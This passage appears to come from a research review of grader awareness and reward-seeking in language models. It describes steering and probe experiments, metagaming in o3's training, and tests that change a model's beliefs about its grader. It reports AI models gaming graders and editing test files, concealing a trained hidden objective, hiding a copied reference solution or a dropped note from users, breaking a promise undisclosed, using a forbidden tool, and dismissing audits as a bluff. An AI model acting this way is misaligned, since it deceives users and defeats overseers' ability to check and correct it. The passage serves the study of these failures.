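The researchers then had the model answer ordinary prompts several times and scored each answer by how many of the biases it exploited. They used DPO, the preference-training method described in the previous section, to favour the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt over the two lowest-scoring ones. This stage covered 46 biases. The researchers held out five others by removing every example where one was relevant. The model had read that reward models have these five biases, but DPO had never trained it to exploit them.

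Sheshadri and colleagues tested five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. DPO made the model exploit both groups more often. Training the model only to imitate high-scoring answers generalized less well to the held-out biases.

If DPO had only built up 46 separate habits, the held-out biases should not have become more common. The biases have little in common as behaviours, since recommending a film does not resemble adding a needless decimal place. Their connection is the documents' claim that reward models rate them highly, so the model seems to have used that claim in choosing how to answer.

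The evidence also fits a slightly different explanation, in which DPO strengthened a tendency to act like other AI systems without giving the model any aim of pleasing a reward model. The documents seem to have taught the model that AI systems commonly behave in these ways. When asked why it gave odds as well as percentages, it replied that many AI language models do so because of biases in their reward models. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using documents that describe the biases but don't mention any AI system that exploits them.

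Sheshadri and colleagues looked for a shared representation using an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. They ranked its features by their activity at the start of the model's replies and examined the top 20. Feature 30277 was active where the model gave a country's population in brackets, recommended a film, urged the user to vote or added pointless decimals. It was also active on the invented documents where they described the biases and where they mentioned the Oxford study.

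This suggests that the model connects its odd habits with what it learned about reward models, but the evidence is weak. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning. The researchers do not report removing the feature to see whether the habits would disappear, so the feature may accompany the exploitation without causing it.

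A final round of training taught the model to conceal its objective. Before this round, an automated questioner could get the model to confess. Afterwards the questioner almost never could, even when the researchers told it the secret in advance. A model's answers about its grader are therefore weak evidence of what the model represents internally.

The experiment shows that a language model can link dozens of unrelated behaviours through information about graders. Because the researchers supplied that information and trained the model to act on it, the experiment does not show that ordinary training creates such a link.

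### Measuring grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes a study of grader awareness during training. The two models are the same network with different safeguards. Grader awareness here means an internal or stated representation that something will grade the output. Anthropic had already looked for unstated grader awareness in the training transcripts of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

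The main tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained to describe the model's activations at one token in a short phrase. Its descriptions can include invented details. Anthropic cautions that a description mentioning a grader shows only that the model associates its situation with grading, not that it reasons about a grader or acts on the thought.

Anthropic divided its coding environments by the risk of "grader hacking", which means exploiting a language model grader to get more reward. There would be no such risk if a test suite alone scored the coding model's patches. But if a language model also scored how the coding model described its work, flattering descriptions could earn reward.

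For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the text the model had written, ran the NLA on their activations, and checked the descriptions for mentions of grading. A Claude model then received a summary of the environment and the transcript, any descriptions that mentioned grading, and the text near those tokens, and decided whether the transcript contained unverbalized grader awareness. It classified the awareness as nominal if the model being studied only noted that a grader existed, or exploitative if that model considered how the grader would interpret its actions.

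The second pass matters because a small error rate per token adds up over many tokens. If an NLA wrongly mentions a grader at 1% of tokens, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false mention among 50 tokens is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. Random NLA errors would not produce this difference unless they were also more common in those environments. Most of the awareness was nominal, and the model almost never stated it.

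A transcript from Anthropic's wider monitoring illustrates the exploitative kind. A coding agent found the reference solution to its task in the repository's history, which the task did not forbid it to consult. In its visible reasoning, the agent recognised that the task was graded, chose to match the reference and justified this as ordinary engineering. The NLA's output at that point described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". The agent's final report to the user did not mention the reference solution.

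### Checking the readings with probes

To check the NLA, Anthropic built linear probes from pairs of short prompts. One prompt was "The Assistant is writing code:", and its partner added that this was happening in a training episode, or that something would grade the code for correctness or style. Write h for the activations at the end of a prompt. The direction for a pair is

v = h(prompt that mentions training or grading) − h(plain prompt).

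The researchers then took the activations a at the same 50 tokens, subtracted the average ā over all the activations they had collected, and measured the cosine similarity

cos(a − ā, v) = (a − ā) · v / (‖a − ā‖ ‖v‖).

This is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Activations from the high-risk environments were closer to these directions than activations from the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, activations were closer in the transcripts that the NLA method had flagged. This second result is more informative because the two groups of environments also differ in their tasks. The agreement between the methods makes it less likely that the NLA's descriptions were made up. But both methods use the same activations, so both could be detecting something that tends to accompany grading, such as formal task descriptions.

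The two methods agreed less well on a related concept, evaluation awareness, which is the model's awareness that it may be in a test. Anthropic measured it with both methods elsewhere in the card, and the scores correlated positively but weakly across transcripts. Anthropic leaves open whether the methods pick up different aspects of evaluation awareness or are just noisy.

Anthropic also tried and failed to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders. Either no feature corresponded to the concept, or the procedure for interpreting features was too crude to find it. Anthropic suggests that both are likely for compound concepts such as "a language model will grade the style of this code". The researchers who replicated the hidden-objective model had an easier task because they knew which odd behaviours to look for and could check which features were active when those behaviours occurred.

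Both nominal and exploitative grader awareness became more common in successive training snapshots, mainly in the high-risk environments, and the nominal kind rose more. A separate monitor read only the model's written reasoning and checked for references to guidelines or instructions that were not in the task. It flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did, but the number it flagged also rose.

This fits the prediction, from the arguments about general habits, that training selects for grader awareness. It could also happen if the model became better at recognising its training environments without this affecting its reward. All these measurements come from a different version of the model, and Anthropic is not confident that the final Mythos 5 developed in the same way.

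### Steering Claude away from grader awareness

To test whether the model uses this information, Anthropic steered it with three directions, each leading from a prompt about grading to the plain prompt about writing code. One grading prompt described a training environment in which something would grade the work. The other two described an assistant exploiting a language-model judge, and one of them specified that the assistant did this through its style. The researchers applied each direction at every layer, weakly enough to leave the quality of the text almost unchanged. As a control, they used a direction built from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

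The study measured three habits that the model often showed when presenting its code. It flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, and declared that it was following the user's instructions. For example, it would show all three if it renamed a variable and then said that the new name was a judgement call, that it wanted to be open about this, and that it had changed only what the user asked for.

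In a random sample of high-risk environments, steering against grader awareness made these habits less common and lowered the part of the reward that depends on the model's behaviour. Steering against the direction related to both style and a language-model judge lowered this part the most.

By the definition used so far, the model represents its grader to some extent, because its activations contain information about grading that affects what it writes. The fall in reward is also relevant to Meinke's toy model, in which training strengthens reasoning about reward only if that reasoning earns more than other approaches. The representation appears to have increased the model's reward in these environments. However, this result does not measure Meinke's skill gap, because Anthropic compared the same model with and without steering, rather than comparing attempts with and without reasoning about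 reward.

The choice of prompts complicates the interpretation, because a direction built from a prompt about exploiting a judge through style may represent ingratiating writing as well as a judge. Steering against it could then suppress the three habits directly, regardless of what the model represents about grading. The direction built from the plainer prompt, which mentions only training and grading, avoids most of this problem.

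Anthropic describes the effects as mostly superficial. Steering changed the presentation of the model's solutions far more than their content, although the researchers did not quantify this. They saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour when they inhibited grader awareness. They note that some of the affected habits are not obviously desirable.

They found little grader awareness in transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday use of the model. Habits that depend on this awareness may therefore be weaker in deployment than in training, even though developers rewarded them. Editing the training prompts to resemble deployment reduced the three habits but lowered measured awareness only modestly, so other features of the prompts also contribute to the habits.

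Anthropic did not directly test whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit its tasks in general. The researchers write that a controlled test would involve steering the model towards grader awareness and checking for more exploitative behaviour.

### Steering Qwen towards an automated grader

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026) describes a related experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts, with the same task in both prompts of a pair. One prompt stated that an automated process, such as a script, would check the answer, and the other that a human would evaluate it. The researchers averaged the differences in activations at the end of the prompts and added the resulting direction at layer 36 while the model worked on unrelated tests. Positive steering pushes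 the model towards the automated grader, and negative steering pushes it towards the human.

Positive steering made the model behave worse in several tests. In simulated office scenarios, it more often took an action that would kill a person and more often leaked company secrets. It behaved slightly better in a third scenario, about blackmail. In text adventures, it sought more power and did more physical harm, but deceived and manipulated other characters less.

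In some tests, the model's reasoning suggests why steering changed its answers. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, and positive steering led the model to give more answers that it knew to be false. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the question looked like trivia and that the expected answer to a trivia question is often the popular misconception. It changed its answer because of this belief about what the grader rewards.

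When a task came with a flawed grading rule, negative steering also made the model more willing to write a better answer that would score lower under the rule. In a chess task against an unbeatable opponent, negative steering made it much more likely to play fairly. Positive steering made it think more about cheating but did not make it cheat more.

Some early, less certain experiments don't fit this pattern. When the researchers steered the model towards a human grader, it flattered users more. It also hacked impossible coding tests more often, usually while openly explaining what it was doing. The researchers suspect that it expected the user to read the explanation and so saw little harm in the hack.

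If a model had learned what different graders reward, we would expect it to change its style and perhaps game more tests. That doesn't explain why it would become less agreeable or kill someone, since no automated grader in the office scenario rewards killing. The researchers therefore propose that the direction shifts the model towards a different persona, a broad pattern of behaviour that it has come to associate with automatically graded tasks. For example, it may act as though it were in a game that it should exploit ruthlessly. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that an automated grader implies nothing real is at stake.

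### Separating who grades from what is graded

The prompts about automated and human graders differ in two ways. They specify who grades the answer, and they also tend to imply different standards, because a script checks whether an answer is correct while a person judges its overall quality. In a follow-up posted in the discussion of *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a commenter separated the two by writing four versions of the grading statement for each of 48 tasks:

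| | Correct or incorrect | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | MC | MQ |
| **Human** | HC | HQ |

If each label stands for the average activations in that condition, the direction for who grades is

E = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2,

and the direction for what is graded is

C = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2.

Adding the two gives MC − HQ, which reconstructs the original direction from automated to human grading. The original direction had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with E and 0.76 with C, so it mixed the two about equally.

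The commenter also compared the direction with several others. Its similarity to a direction for ruthless as opposed to ethical behaviour was 0.02, and to one for exploiting loopholes it was 0.005. The direction therefore changes how ruthlessly the model acts without obviously pointing towards ruthlessness. Its similarity was zero to a direction for simply mentioning an automated grader, but 0.54 to a direction for machines as opposed to humans in a setting with no grading.

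This last pair of numbers limits what the experiment can show about grader awareness. The direction distinguishes between kinds of grader, and part of it distinguishes machines from people generally, but it does not encode whether a grader is present. Anthropic's experiment instead computed its directions by comparing prompts about grading with a prompt that did not mention it.

The commenter then steered the model with each component, after removing its overlap with the other, and with a random direction as a control. The first number in each cell below shows the result of a small push towards the human or quality side, and the second shows the result of an equal push towards the machine or correctness side. The "hacking gap" is how far an answer's score under a flawed grading rule exceeds its general quality.

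| Direction | Killing | Leaking | Hacking gap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% / 88% | 72% / 88% | 13 / 23 | 87.0% / 82.3% |
| Who grades | 72% / 72% | 72% / 72% | 12 / 23 | 87.0% / 83.8% |
| What is graded | 56% / 78% | 50% / 92% | 18 / 15 | 84.8% / 84.2% |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 78% / 62% | 18 / 17 | 84.1% / 85.1% |

Killing and leaking in the office scenarios depend on what is graded, and a model that expects a verdict of correct or incorrect takes more harmful actions there. The hacking gap and truthfulness depend mostly on who grades, and a model that expects a machine to grade its work games the grading rule more.

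The random direction hardly affects the hacking gap, so the ten-point change from the original direction is probably real. But the random direction changes the rate of leaking by 16 points, as much as the original direction does but with the opposite sign. At three times the strength, it changes the rate of killing by 18 points and the rate of leaking by 46, so the office scenarios are evidently sensitive to almost any disturbance.

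The commenter's personality tests also only partly reproduced the original findings. Under strong steering towards an automated grader, the model's agreeableness fell from 77 to 62 on a 100-point scale and its desire for power rose from 19 to 33. Its Machiavellianism score stayed at 34, whereas it rose in the original experiment.

A further control tested whether the harm came from steering towards an automated grader or away from a human one. It used a direction built from prompts that mention a human grader and prompts that mention no grader. In the office scenarios, steering towards the human grader again made the model behave better, but steering away from it did not make the model behave worse. The harm therefore seems to come from steering towards the automated grader. The results were less clear in the text adventures.

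### Beliefs about the grader or habits tied to context

Steering cannot easily distinguish a model that acts on a belief about its grader from one that acts out of habit. The first model might represent that a script will check its answer, work out what the script rewards and act accordingly. The second might have learned habits from training on automatically scored tasks, such as treating every problem as a puzzle to beat, which cues of automated scoring then trigger. Both models would carry information about the grader and respond to steering, but only the first would be reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense.

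The Qwen researchers think habits explain nearly all of their results. Qwen seldom reasons explicitly about a grader, although it often considers which benchmark a question might come from. One of the researchers expects that habits may matter more than deliberate reasoning even in the most capable models. A commenter disagreed, because stronger models regularly reason about graders in writing and because changing what a model believes about its grader changes its behaviour. The commenter also suspected that small models, unlike larger ones, generalise by adopting extreme personas.

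Anthropic's results are compatible with either view. Steering Claude reduced a few presentation habits, but the model could have produced those habits by considering what a judge likes or simply because it had learned to write that way in certain kinds of task. The NLA's descriptions of exploitative awareness, to the extent that they are accurate, favour the first explanation for a minority of episodes.

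The two experiments used different methods, so the difference in severity does not necessarily mean that Qwen is more misaligned than Claude. Anthropic used weak steering to remove a signal that was already active. The Qwen researchers added a signal to tasks that may not have triggered it, and they accept that this could produce behaviour that no realistic prompt would. Their preliminary experiments with reworded prompts and no steering gave results in the same direction as the steering experiments.

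### Grader awareness in later Claude models

Anthropic has continued to find internal signs of grader awareness, but later system cards do not repeat the measurements by type of coding environment, so they do not show whether internal awareness has risen or fallen since Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a search of transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. A Claude model with an NLA looked for differences between Opus 5's internal representations and its words. In the first category of findings that Anthropic lists, Opus 5 represented its task as a graded evaluation. In one example, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the NLA produced the phrases "maybe the grader is lenient"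 and "the grader likely won't care". Opus 5 then reported the double-counted total without the note. Neither the prompt nor Opus 5's text had mentioned a grader.

Opus 5 also showed signs of grader awareness outside training. While someone at Anthropic was using a near-final version, it fetched a web page with a tool that its instructions prohibited. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it was considering how a grader would see this. The researchers examined this transcript because of the violation, so it doesn't contradict the low rate they found in ordinary use of Mythos 5, but it shows that the representation can be active in deployment.

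Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar search. In one simulated conversation, a user heavily dependent on the model asked it to make major life decisions. The model declined and encouraged the user to turn to friends and a therapist. The NLA described the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example". A model can represent its situation as graded and still do what its developers want. The representation in this case does not show whether the model would have behaved differently without a grader.

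The card does report how often the model put grader awareness into words. A Claude model read transcripts from throughout reinforcement learning and marked those in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. At the start of training, most transcripts of long agentic coding tasks contained such reasoning. When Anthropic separated the tasks by type and length, the rate changed little during training. Opus 5 reasoned about graders roughly as often as Mythos 5.1 on matched tasks from 16 coding environments that Anthropic had selected for high grader awareness.

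These figures are not comparable with the rise that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. The earlier monitor of written reasoning checked for references to nonexistent instructions, a narrower target than any reasoning about a grader, and the training environments may also have differed.

The high rate at the start is evidence against the premise that Turner withdrew, that a model's early computations have nothing to do with reward. Because the model already reasons about graders in most attempts at these tasks, reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning from the beginning. The habit may come from earlier models, since Anthropic's training data include text that other models generated. The rate does not rise further, which suggests that attempts that mention a grader do not earn much more reward in these environments than other attempts.

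In environments designed to train alignment and general helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, about 5% of transcripts contained such reasoning at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness more concerning in these environments because a model that recognises an alignment grader may undermine the oversight the grader is meant to provide.

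## Whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

The coding model is reward-seeking only if its beliefs about what the grader rewards change the code it writes. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in models' written reasoning. More recently, they have changed what models believe and observed how they behave.

### Talk of graders during o3's training

OpenAI's o3 writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this reasoning in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in 2026. They followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training, and used an automated monitor to mark the samples that contained metagaming.

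Metagaming became more common in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so o3 noticing alignment tests cannot explain all of the growth in metagaming. When researchers afterwards asked o3 to tell tests from real conversations, it had not become significantly better at doing so. This suggests that o3 became more inclined to reason about its situation, but not more able to.

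Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming, although it gives a model more chances to mention a grader. In a test called Log Falsification, the model has a strong incentive to falsify readings that exceed a legal limit. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily in this test, while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed about the same.

The model's reasoning about the evaluation also depended on how its score would affect deployment. In another test, OpenAI told the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Such reasoning became much more common over training in this version, but not in a version where a score below the threshold would block deployment. If the reasoning were just a verbal habit that had spread everywhere, it would have become more common in both versions.

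Later checkpoints also searched their environment for a grader more often, so their behaviour changed as well as their language. They increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to some outside source of oversight. The researchers noticed this only after reading many transcripts by hand, and counting uses of the word "reward" would have missed it.

Misbehaviour did not generally rise as metagaming increased. In one test, the model filled in a survey privately and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if its answers looked too power-seeking. The model reasoned about a widening range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to its starting level. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments, and the researchers found no sign of the malicious persona that some models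 adopt after training on bad behaviour.

Safety training later removed most of this reasoning in some settings but not in others. Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in a test where the model faces an impossible coding task and can pretend to have finished it. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

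Log Falsification may have fallen so much because o3 learned to report honestly for the right reasons, or because it learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these explanations apart.

Stated metagaming is rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's recent internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

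### A stray hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports experiments with a prompt similar to the one in which a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number to satisfy a stray grader. In this version the hint favours odd numbers, and the researchers counted how often o3 followed it instead of the user's instruction.

Whether the model followed the hint depended on the name of the reward field. It ignored the hint when the researchers renamed the field "cost" or "loss", but followed it more and more often as training went on when they called the field "score" or "grade". The late checkpoint even followed a hint written in brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, after decoding it through reasoning alone.

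The researchers then told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and, in increasingly emphatic terms, that they did not want this. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time, even when the prompt warned that auditors would check almost every response or that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to read.

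The model is therefore unlikely to have simply been confused about the instruction. But the hint is part of the prompt, so the model may read it as a clue to what the prompt writer really wants. The researchers cautiously treat the results as a sign of which interpretation the model leans towards and how that changes during training. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3.

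### Why stated reasons are ambiguous

Suppose the coding model writes, "To get higher reward, I should make the tests pass." Turner gives four readings of such a remark. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from pretraining text, in which AI systems often talk about reward. It may want reward as a means to another goal, or it may value reward for its own sake. The wording is consistent with all four readings, but only the last conflicts with Turner's 2022 argument.

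A model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about a grader.

One critic objects to the concept of metagaming because it depends on a line between what belongs to a task's story and what lies outside it, and only the person who wrote the task knows where that line is. Two people might send the coding model the same bug report. One has not thought about grading, while the other plans to run tests and expects the model to bear them in mind. Reasoning about the tests would be metagaming in the first case and ordinary diligence in the second. Because the model sees the same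 text in both cases, it can only tell them apart by reasoning about the author, which may itself count as metagaming.

At least one transcript in OpenAI's study is open to this objection. The question was whether a certain text was part of how developers oversee the model. Much of the reasoning that counted as metagaming was just the model trying to work out where this odd question came from. A defender of the study accepted that the concept needs a more precise definition but pointed to clearer cases, such as a model that decides not to break a rule because a monitor the task never mentioned might notice.

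The same critic suggests a test to tell trained habits from flexible pursuit of reward. A coding model with a habit of adding comments would keep adding them after learning that its grader dislikes comments, whereas a model pursuing reward would stop. The test would not rely on the model's own account of its reasons.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues use synthetic document fine-tuning to test whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. They train a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that present a claim about the grader as true. The claims concern three choices of Python style with no right answer: whether to build a list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or a for-loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail at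 once.

The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on that knowledge. If they did, the model might simply imitate that system, which could explain Sheshadri and colleagues' results.

The researchers first instilled a belief about one party at a time, and the test failed. They trained a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership on documents about a fictional European law that requires list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions for the leadership's sake. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The researchers call this belief transfer. It would also affect a model with no interest in reward, since a model that learns the grader rewards comprehensions might infer that users like them too.

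The remedy is to give the grader and users opposing preferences. One copy of the model learns from documents that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The documents about each party are equal in number and almost exactly equal in length, at about 10 million tokens per party. If the first copy uses more comprehensions than the second, it can't be doing so to serve users, because it believes they want for-loops.

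Write G for the grader, D for the other party, f for a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f for its opposite. R(G_f, D_¬f) is then the share of programs with the feature when the grader prefers it and the other party does not. The log-odds gap is

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f),

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Suppose the first copy of the coding model uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 50%. The gap in log-odds is then ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5) = 1.39 − 0 = 1.39. If the rates were 98% and 90%, the difference would shrink from 30 percentage points to 8, but the gap in log-odds would grow to 3.89 − 2.20 = 1.69. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would give an infinite value, so the researchers add one imaginary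 program with the feature and one without it to each count.

The gap only compares two parties' influence on the model, so a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both or gives both equal weight. The researchers therefore test the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law, which they expected to matter least.

### Checking the test on models with known aims

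To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. For each version, they instructed the original model to serve that party in tasks where the parties' wishes conflicted, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the original model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own goal, and trained the new version on the results.

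On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three models. For example, when the users were the other party, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed in their use of comprehensions by a raw 81 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The user-pleasing model did less well on three further sets of tasks, where the average gap slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing model had learned its aim least thoroughly of the three. Training still moved its gap towards users on every set of tasks. The test is therefore more reliable for comparing a model before and after training than for deciding which party a single model favours.

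Two models from Redwood Research were a harder check because Højmark and colleagues had not helped make them. Both had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. On comprehensions, the trained gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by an average raw difference of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, favoured it by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood's staff already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly.

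None of the documents mentioned test files or any other way to cheat. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change its quotation marks or loops to suit the grader. The result suggests that learning to cheat made the models more responsive to graders in general, at least on tasks like these.

Fine-tuning on the documents also changed how the models cheated. Afterwards, the gpt-oss-120b hacker edited test files in only 2% of attempts, no more than the original model did after the same fine-tuning. But it still wrote a special case into its solution to make an impossible test pass 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original.

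### The gap across o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew between the first checkpoint and the last, and the estimated probability of an increase rounded to 100% in each case. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so o3 had not just become more responsive to authorities in general.

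The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence for it was weak on realistic programming exercises. In tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably fell.

A later checkpoint might show a larger gap because it remembers the documents better. Every checkpoint could report what it had learned when asked directly, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often while working, even in chains of thought of similar length. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still appeared to grow, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each comparison with the grader. This check had little data, because on ten of the task sets it kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's samples.

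Another possible explanation is that the model associates graders with programming more closely than it does users or executives. As it became a better programmer, it might then have recalled the documents about graders more easily. The researchers suggest setting the grader against PEP 8, the official Python style guide, but have not done so. They consider this explanation less likely because the gap also grew in tasks involving ethical and safety conflicts, though they measured only code style there too.

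### Keeping a promise

Quotation marks matter little, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the model a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

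| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. In both columns the leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards, so the late checkpoint usually followed the grader over its developer, whether or not the grader rewarded honesty.

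In a transcript the researchers picked by hand, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its word. It made the promise, then broke it without telling the user.

Before fine-tuning on the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect, making it keep the promise nine times out of ten. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break the promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest whatever it believed about the grader.

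The pattern also appeared in Log Falsification, where changing the belief had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it believes the test rewards honesty, so its score would be weak evidence of how it would behave under a different grader.

### What a gap leaves open

A gap in behaviour shows that a model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does, but not why it cares what the grader rewards. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argued that following such an obvious hint suggests that the model wants reward on the current task, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to reveal its misbehaviour for so little gain.

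A defender of the work replied that the late checkpoint had never been trained to appear aligned, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from seeking reward openly. It might also judge, correctly, that no developer would extensively retrain a model over a toy example. A model that began seeking reward to serve a long-term goal could even come to do so by habit, and stop thinking about the goal in most situations. Offering this checkpoint a deal would not reveal its motive, because it reasons at such length about a test's real purpose that its answer would fit almost any interpretation.

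The result also depends on whether the model recognises the grader in the documents as its own. The documents describe an OpenAI system that scores code during reinforcement learning. o3 talks of "watchers" and "scoreboards", which suggests that its own concept of the grader may be broader or stranger. If the two concepts differ, the documents could change a belief that has little to do with what the model pursues. Højmark and colleagues take their results as some evidence that the concepts match well enough, but they warn that further reinforcement learning could produce concepts that ordinary documents cannot describe.

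A small gap is especially hard to interpret. The test worked reliably only after many revisions to the documents and the training recipe, and models often failed to recall the documents in more complex tasks, so a gap near zero on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. Future models might also detect that someone has altered their beliefs and hide what they would otherwise do.

Some documents may be more believable than others, which could favour one party and distort the gap for a single model. This would less easily explain a change between checkpoints that saw the same documents. The list of parties is also incomplete, and OpenAI's published rules for its models might have more influence than any party listed.

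Most of the tasks were short programming tasks, unlike the long projects where misbehaviour would do the most harm. The rising trend comes from a single training run, and all four checkpoints predate safety training. The released o3 follows the toy hint less often, but that does not show whether safety training removed the tendency or only trained the model to suppress it in some situations.

### Grader-pleasing and separate personas

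*RL creates split personas* (2026) suggests why the same model might seek reward in some situations and not in others. It starts from Anthropic's persona selection model, which compares a language model to an actor who can play many characters, including the assistant that users meet. On this account, reinforcement learning teaches the model to adopt whichever character earns reward in each setting.

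If a set of difficult coding tasks rewards a model for cheating, training on them makes the model more willing to cheat in general and, separately, in tasks like these. Other training that does not reward cheating weakens the general tendency but leaves much of the specific one, so the model ends up honest in conversation but still willing to cheat in certain coding tasks.

A persona in this sense includes beliefs as well as values. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a software package as part of an attack. It recognised that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A model has an incentive to decide that its surroundings are simulated if cheating there earns reward and training never penalises it for deciding this wrongly.

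A model rewarded for an arbitrary behaviour whenever the word "banana" appears would probably learn the behaviour without believing that a grader likes it. But the persona account alone does not explain why o3 talked about graders more as training went on. *RL creates split personas* suggests, with about 30% confidence, that such talk is motivated reasoning. A model that starts out well behaved may find it easier to write that the grader would want something than that it is about to misbehave.

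The style experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The model didn't need an excuse for choosing double quotation marks, yet its choice changed with what it believed the grader wanted. A commenter on the post also pointed out that steering Claude away from grader awareness lowered its reward even when it was not misbehaving, so reasoning about graders seems to be useful even without misbehaviour.

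The two accounts are compatible if one of the personas tries to please the grader. Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of real reward hacks, and the resulting model acted for reward even when this was harmful or deceptive, but appeared aligned in situations with no obvious grader or reward. The critic of metagaming reports a similar contrast from informal, uncontrolled observations of everyday use. When Claude saw a numerical score after each attempt, it tried to raise the score and neglected everything else the user cared about. Its work came much closer to the user's intentions when it instead received the scoring guide as a description of what the user wanted.

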